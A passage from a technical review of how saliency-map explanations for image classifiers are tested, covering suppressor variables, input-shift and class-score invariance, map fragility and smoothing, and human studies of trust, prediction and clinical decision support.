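which is always right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and a normal distribution, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label only 69% of the time. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable, because it removes noise from another input.

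When $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient times input gives (3, −2), as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, so the model depends on $x_2$ and a faithful map must highlight it.

Haufe and colleagues used simple examples of this kind in 2014 to show that even the weights of a linear model can mislead. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, found that most of the explanation methods they studied give a suppressor non-zero importance when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. They present this as an important limit on what anyone can conclude from the methods' output. The limit applies when a map is used to learn about the data. The map is still correct about the model, and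 a method that gave $x_2$ a score of zero would miss an input the model uses.

The same thing could happen in a photograph. If a network that detects skin lesions estimates the overall lighting from a plain corner of the image and subtracts it, a faithful map highlights that corner. An auditor might mistake the corner for a spurious feature like the horse tag, but removing it would make the network less accurate.

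Suppressors also complicate the design of planted tests. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a map of what contributes to a model's performance should not highlight features that are independent of the label. In this example $x_2$ is independent of the label, yet without it accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. Showing the model $x_2$ alone wouldn't reveal its role either, since the model's accuracy is then 50%. Changing $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ fixed does reveal it.

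### From planted cues to natural ones

The main doubt about all these tests is that their results may not carry over to cues that nobody planted. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world settings, and proposes a shared collection of decoy datasets and deliberately faulty models. More variety would help, because planted cues tend to be unusually easy to isolate. A planted tag typically has a sharp outline and appears in every image of one class, whereas the natural horse tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse photographs. The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the image, which has no clear boundary and belongs in most photographs of boats.

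Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their images may still fail on real ones. But they argue that their test is easier, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too. This argument is reasonable when the cue is large and obvious, like a pasted dog. It is less convincing when the test model is unusual, like a network trained on random labels, because a method could fail on that model and still work on an ordinary network.

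Researchers can test saliency methods on natural data once they know a cue that a classifier uses. The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are two such cues in a natural dataset, and editing the images has confirmed that particular classifiers use them. Zhou and colleagues argue that direct evaluation on natural data is impossible because the cues that maps should find are by definition unknown, but that no longer applies to these two cues. A collection of such classifiers would still favour some methods over others, since both cues were found with layer-wise relevance propagation.

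## Checking that the map is stable

A test with a planted cue needs a specially trained model. An easier check, which works on any model, is to change something that doesn't affect the prediction and see whether the map changes. If the model is only rewritten in a form that gives the same answer for every picture, any change in the map is an artefact of the method. But if the picture itself is changed, even invisibly, the model may be using it differently, and then a faithful map has to change.

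### Shifting every input

The scale for pixel values is arbitrary. One program may encode black as 0 and white as 1, and another may encode them as −1 and 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) asked whether this choice affects the map.

A model that adds two features has weights (1, 1) and bias 0. For the input (2, 0), gradient times input gives (2, 0). If we add (0, 3) to every input and subtract 3 from the bias, every output stays the same. The input (2, 0) becomes (2, 3), and its output is still 2. But gradient times input now gives (2, 3), so the second feature looks more important than the first.

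The same trick works on any network. If a first-layer unit has weights $w$ and bias $b$, shifting the inputs by $m$ and changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$ gives

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers, so the outputs and the gradients stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues tested this shift on a network for handwritten digits. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps before and after the shift, while the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros changed. SmoothGrad's maps stayed the same only when those of the method it was averaging did.

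One reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. In the example, the baseline then moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3), and Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0) both before and after the shift. Kindermans and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients passed when they recomputed a black baseline after the shift, as a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. It failed when they added a checkerboard to every image, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. The recomputed baseline was still uniform, but a black image given the same shift would contain the checkerboard. Integrated Gradients always passes if the baseline receives the same shift as the data, so the failure comes from the rule for choosing the baseline.

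"A baseline of zeros" is ambiguous unless someone specifies which image the zeros represent. Many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network, so zeros represent a uniform image of that colour. Subtracting each pixel's own average would cancel any fixed shift, though Kindermans and colleagues warn that normalisation can't handle every transformation.

The raw gradient passes this test but fails a similar one. Measuring the second input in units half as large doubles its values and halves its weight. Gradient times input doesn't change, but the gradient goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5).

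### Adding the same score to every class

Class scores have a similar freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

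However, the gradient of the class score becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be any function of the image. Suppose the "dog" score is $x_1$, the "cat" score is $-x_1$, and we add $g = 10x_2$ to both. The gradient for "dog" goes from (1, 0) to (1, 10), so the map highlights $x_2$, which has no effect on either probability.

Ordinary training does little to rule this out, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different class-score gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in an altered VGG19. The altered network's class-score heatmaps tended to look the same whatever the class, while its probability heatmaps were the same as the original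 network's. Implementation invariance is therefore weaker than it sounds for maps that explain class scores, since it covers only networks with identical class scores.

Explaining the probability removes $g$, but brings back an old problem. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \Big( \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k \Big)$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $\nabla g$ cancels inside the bracket. But if $P_c$ is almost 1, the sum nearly equals $\nabla S_c$, so the whole map is close to zero. Gradients of the loss have the same weakness, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate them.

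Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid class-score gradients altogether. A less drastic solution is to explain the difference between two class scores, or between one class score and the average over all classes. Either way, $g$ cancels, and the softmax can't flatten the result. In the example, "dog" minus "cat" is $2x_1$ with or without $g$, and its gradient is (2, 0). In deletion tests, a change in the class score includes any change in $g$, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead.

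Whether it is better to explain probabilities or class scores may also depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that class activation methods did better with probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better with class scores. Results for plain gradient methods varied.

Class-score gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they look sensible because a network's class scores also carry information about what images of each class look like. When they trained a ResNet-18 to strengthen this property, its gradients did better on a pixel-removal test, and when they weakened it, the gradients did worse. However, the strengthened network's gradients also scored better as explanations of an ordinary network than that network's own gradients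 did. This suggests that the test partly rewarded smooth maps, as other removal tests do.

### When the picture barely changes

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether the map came from the gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. That is well above the 2% or so expected by chance in a 224 by 224 image, and the maps kept their overall shape. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a much larger effect and could move the bright area to a different part of the picture.

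In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs in ways that were hard to see, making the map of one photograph closely resemble the map of another. This worked for all six methods they tried, including guided backpropagation and LRP, and for four network designs. The predicted class never changed, and the typical change in the network's output was around 0.001. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on could use this technique, so a map from an interested party needs independent checking.

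### Curvature

These maps are fragile because the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring inputs. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The output is 1.01 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Each input changed by only 0.01, and the map reversed. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes, and it is infinite at sharp corners like this one, which every ReLU can add.

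A function called softplus rounds the corner off:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to a ReLU. With β = 10 in place of the ReLU above, the two gradients are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), so the map hardly changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give a bound for a single unit with weights $w$ and activation function $H$:

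$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \max_z |H''(z)| \; \|w\|^2 \; \|x' - x\|$$

For softplus, $H''$ has a maximum of β/4, so halving β halves the greatest possible change. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound for whole softplus networks that is also proportional to β.

The number of pixels also affects stability. If a unit's $d$ weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the unit's sum by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. This is about $388\varepsilon$ for a 224 × 224 colour image, but only $55\varepsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image. Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps of CIFAR-10 images were indeed more robust than maps of larger images.

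### Smoothing the network

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing the network's ReLUs with softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the map, and using the original network for predictions. Computing the map this way takes one forward and one backward pass. They proved that, for a network with one layer, the resulting map equals the one SmoothGrad would produce with infinitely many samples of a particular kind of noise. In deeper networks, the two methods gave similar maps.

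However, the map then describes the smoothed network, which may behave quite differently from the original. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far small changes to an image could turn a gradient map, on a scale from 0 to about 2. Replacing the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 cut this from 0.61 to 0.00, but it also cut accuracy from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for their ten classes. Accuracy may fall less in other networks or with a larger β, but anyone using this method should check that the smoothed network still makes the same predictions.

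Training can reduce curvature without this mismatch. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a larger learning rate alone lowered the ResNet-50's sensitivity to 0.10 and raised its accuracy to 83%. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. They trained all these networks from scratch on an easy dataset, so the gains may not carry over to large pretrained models. The approach also doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the network as it is.

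The gains often didn't extend to attention maps. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token can move more weight between tokens than a head that spreads its weight evenly. Higher learning rates made attention more concentrated, and so potentially less stable.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable against noise added to the images. But on all three datasets it slightly worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. Blurring the feature maps inside the network recovered part of the lost stability, and people in a user study preferred the resulting maps.

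The result may be worse partly because adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which can raise the ratio even if the maps don't change more. The loss of accuracy is clearer. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with both adversarial training and blurring.

### Why stability is not faithfulness

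A stable map is not necessarily faithful. A map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing, and an edge detector is fairly stable even though it doesn't use the network. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that smoothing and robust training can also make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful.

An unstable map can also be faithful, because a faithful map of an erratic model must be erratic. In the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a very small change to the first input affects the output at (1.01, 1) but not at (1, 1.01), so both gradient maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own results, too, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each image, and the fragility belongs to the network.

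That defence works only if the question is how the output responds to small changes in the input. Replacing an input with 0 has almost the same effect at both points. For the first input, it lowers the output by 0.01 at one point and doesn't change it at the other. A user who reads the gradient maps as showing the effect of replacement would wrongly conclude that the effects completely reverse between the two points.

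Smoothing can therefore make a map both more stable and more faithful when the question is about larger changes to the input. For random Gaussian changes with standard deviation σ, the linear prediction of the output with the smallest average squared error uses the average gradient over those changes. SmoothGrad estimates this average if it keeps the signs of the gradients. At (1.01, 1) with σ = 0.2, the average gradient is about (0.51, 0.49), which correctly shows that the two inputs matter almost equally at that scale. A user should choose σ to match the size of the changes they are asking about, rather than to make the map look steadier.

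### Stability on transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 photographs. One of its measures, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map across a few slightly altered copies of the image, so lower values mean more stable maps. The table includes Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows.

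| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.770 | 2.692 | 1.240 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.887 | 1.110 | 1.114 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242 | 0.699 | 0.638 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273 | 1.939 | 0.204 |
| RISE | 0.327 | 0.186 | 0.273 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.090 | – |

Grad-CAM is among the most stable methods on two of these networks and among the least stable on ViT-B/16, so a result from one architecture is weak evidence about another. Rollout is the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but its brightest pixel fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. This comparison doesn't test faithfulness, but rollout is stable partly because it doesn't use the part of the network that chooses between classes.

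Rollout was also the most stable method in *AtomEx* (2026), on a vision transformer tested on recognising beagles. Under noise that did not change the model's decision, the highlighted region's overlap with the original was 0.94 for rollout, 0.66 for Grad-CAM and 0.58 for Integrated Gradients, where 1 is a perfect match. Grad-CAM was more stable than Integrated Gradients here, the reverse of their order on ViT-B/16 in the table, but this test used only 43 images.

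When an image is shifted, rotated or flipped, its saliency map should change in the same way. *DAVE* (2026) shows that maps from AttnLRP and another transformer method, LeGrad, become inconsistent when the image is rotated by 5 degrees and shifted 20 pixels across and 8 down. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains transformers to rely on the same evidence when an image is flipped from left to right. By the paper's own measure, this training raised the stability of ViT-B/16's maps from 0.14 to 0.27, though accuracy fell slightly.

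Some of this inconsistency may reflect a real change in how the network uses the image. The transformer in the *DAVE* example cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so after a shift of 20 pixels the patches contain different pieces of the object, and the network may well use them differently. One can test this by covering the same part of the object in both versions of the image and comparing how much the class's probability drops. If the drops differ as the maps do, the network has changed what it relies on. If the drops are the same, the change in the map is misleading, at least as an answer to the replacement question.

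## Testing whether the map helps people

People use saliency maps to make decisions, such as whether to accept a diagnosis or approve a classifier. A map can be faithful and stable without helping anyone decide well. Studies with people measure three things: whether a map matches regions that people marked, whether people like or trust it, and whether they make better judgments with it. A good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other two, and none of them measures faithfulness directly.

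### Agreement with human annotations

The simplest score is the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its brightest pixel falls inside the region that a person marked, and the hit rate is the share of cases with a hit. Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. It keeps the map's pixels above some threshold as a region $M$ and compares this with the marked region $H$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

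IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap. It can disagree with the hit-or-miss score. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a map of fluid around a lung that scored a hit but had an IoU of only 0.078. In another example, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682, but the single point the radiologist chose was a miss.

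In a study published in a journal in 2022, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others did the same independently to show how closely experts agree. The researchers then tested seven saliency methods on networks trained without the outlines. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but in the preprint's figures its IoU was 26.6% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', so agreement between radiologists isn't an upper limit.

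A map can also score well just because anatomy is predictable. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a fixed guess would often locate it. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) compares maps with a baseline that uses only position, and the maps beat it on a minority of findings. Radiologists did beat it, so the baseline isn't impossibly hard to beat.

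### When the model is at fault

Saporta and colleagues' classifier was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.357. Grad-CAM may have highlighted regions the network didn't rely on, or the network may have relied on something other than the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a localisation score can't distinguish between these explanations.

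Even a perfect map of a good model can have a low IoU. Suppose a dog covers 400 cells of a grid and a network recognises it by its head, which covers 80. A map that marks exactly the head scores a hit, but its IoU is 80/400, or 0.2. If the network relies on the background instead, a faithful map scores a miss and has an IoU of 0.

*Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) makes this argument about segmentation, the task of outlining whole objects. Researchers often use saliency maps as rough outlines for training segmentation models because hand-drawn outlines are expensive. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the IoU with the true outlines was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for Kernel SHAP. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average, which is hard to reconcile with an IoU of 0.70 because IoU cannot exceed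 the share of the object covered. Coverage was measured against outlines from SAM 2, a segmentation model, which may explain some of the difference.

Saliency maps that outline objects poorly can still help locate them. Somani and Prasad combined several maps and used the result as a location hint for SAM 2, whose outlines then reached a mean IoU of 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full outlines. Much of this accuracy comes from SAM 2 itself, which had already learned the shapes of objects from over a billion outlines.

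Covering the object and the highlighted region in turn can show whether a poor overlap is the map's fault or the model's.

### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and blurred feature maps. For each of 20 images, the students saw one map from each version, without knowing which version had produced it. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table compares their average ratings with the networks' accuracy on ordinary images.

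| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students put more trust in the networks that make about twice as many mistakes. Those networks resist deliberate attacks much better, but the students were judging ordinary images. Their comments suggest they were responding to how the maps looked. They called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object.

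The ratings also can't show which maps were more accurate, because every map was a plain gradient and so represented the slopes of its own network equally well. For the "sufficiency" question, the students judged whether they had enough information to understand the decision, but nobody tested whether they did understand it. In Adebayo and colleagues' debugging study, participants at least had to decide whether to recommend a model that the researchers knew was sound or faulty.

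Ratings can still help show whether people will accept an explanation, and heatmaps don't always get the highest ratings. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study of 118 people that compared LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation with counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants, who weren't medical experts, rated the counterfactual images higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction.

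### Predicting what a model will do

A more demanding test is whether people who have studied a model's maps can predict its answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for such a test:

1. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and saliency maps.
2. They then predicted the model's answers on seven new images, without maps.
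3. They repeated both steps twice with other images.

One group saw predictions but no maps. Another saw an older kind of map, which marks conspicuous places in a photograph and does not depend on the classifier. No participant saw more than one kind of map. A method's utility is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, combined over the three rounds. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

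Participants predicted a classifier's answers in three tasks. In the first, a biased classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. In the third, an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier got half of the examples wrong, so knowing the right answer didn't help participants predict the classifier's answer.

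| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy on the huskies was about 82% with Grad-CAM and 62% without maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the huskies, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes.

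The gains are good evidence that the maps contained information about the model, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new images, and maps that didn't depend on the model didn't help. The gains don't show that any particular map was correct, and a low score doesn't show that a method is unfaithful. Gradient maps, for example, may also have marked the snow, but in a speckled pattern that was harder to read.

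Colin and colleagues suggest that maps didn't help people with the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears of both species, a person still doesn't know whether the model uses their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but there were only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could have produced the same pattern.

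Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. They conclude that focusing on faithfulness seems to make methods less useful. This goes too far, because a deletion test that replaces pixels with black can underrate Grad-CAM, which was the most useful method on the husky images.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

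Users often need to know whether to believe a particular prediction. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help with this, using 950 people in 19 studies of 50 each. In the first task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation of one prediction, with the class name hidden, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

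Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But no group did the task without explanations, so the study doesn't show that the maps caused the belief. Participants may simply have assumed that the model was usually right.

In the second task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct. They also guessed which class the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

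| Grad-CAM maps of birds | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Found the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, participants identified its choice about half the time, but their accuracy in identifying the true species was close to chance. A faithful map could well produce this pattern, because it would show the evidence behind the model's wrong choice. The results are therefore evidence against using Grad-CAM to catch errors, but not against its faithfulness. On ImageNet photographs, participants identified the model's wrong choice only 35.6% of the time, so they learned less about the model from those maps.

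Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and participants' confidence in the prediction. Participants still valued the explanations. Before switching to a model without them, they wanted it to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Catching errors at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested without human readers the common assumption that a sensible heatmap is a sign of a correct diagnosis. If it is, a computer should be able to detect errors from maps that highlight the wrong place. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Depending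 on the network and site, 47% to 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong.

For each map, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. They then measured how often this ratio was higher for a correct finding than for a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, the result was 0.484 at the original hospital. Using the network's own confidence instead of the ratio gave 0.646. In Hanoi, the result for the maps was 0.618, still below the 0.685 for confidence.

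Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the original hospital didn't help much either. It never improved the detector by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. At the same confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so the detector used the map score in the wrong direction there.

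These maps passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. The map score is crude, though. Over 97% of the DenseNet's maps for reported findings were more concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, and a wrong diagnosis can be based on a real shadow in the lung. The score also can't detect that a map marks a rib and not a tumour, which a radiologist might notice. The study is strong evidence against using the maps as an automatic alarm, but weaker evidence about what an expert could learn from them.

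### Clinicians with and without explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy, and six came with AI predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

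With normal models and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

This result is serious for anyone who relies on heatmaps as a safeguard, because heatmaps are supposed to help people catch biased models. But it doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. Even a perfectly faithful map fails as a safeguard if clinicians don't notice that it highlights the wrong region, or don't know what to conclude from it.

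*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* separated the effect of the map from that of the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% with the maps added. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct reading for every five surgeons. Because the conditions came in a fixed order, even that gain may have come from practice.

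*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested several explanation techniques and did find that explanations improved accuracy. But all the AI advice in the study was correct, so anything that persuaded participants to follow it would have raised their accuracy. The same persuasion would do harm when the advice is wrong. To distinguish better judgment from greater compliance, a trial has to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues' trial did.

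### Comparing all three kinds of evaluation

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the same maps with subjective ratings, objective tasks and mathematical measures. The researchers randomly assigned 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps. They then estimated how accurately a ResNet-50 would classify that class, and guessed which of six more photographs the network would classify correctly.

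| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong guesses about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

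Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to better accuracy estimates than either alternative, and to significantly fewer wrong guesses than LIME. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion. A method chosen by one kind of evaluation may therefore not be the best on another.

Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw its colours on top of the photograph, while guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it and LIME only a faint one. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. A ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the study's photographs were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 25% of the time, a lower error rate than any of the groups had.

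Kares and colleagues also checked whether the mathematical measures predicted how well participants estimated the network's accuracy. For guided backpropagation and LIME, better deletion scores went with better estimates. For Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, estimates were also better when more of the map fell inside the object's box. For several other measures, better scores went with worse estimates, as with insertion scores for LIME. These links are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for other differences between the classes, such as how hard they were to judge.

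Kares and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM is better for helping users and that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, though they call the evidence inconclusive. They base the advice about audits on too few measures and overlook how little guided backpropagation's maps depend on the class.
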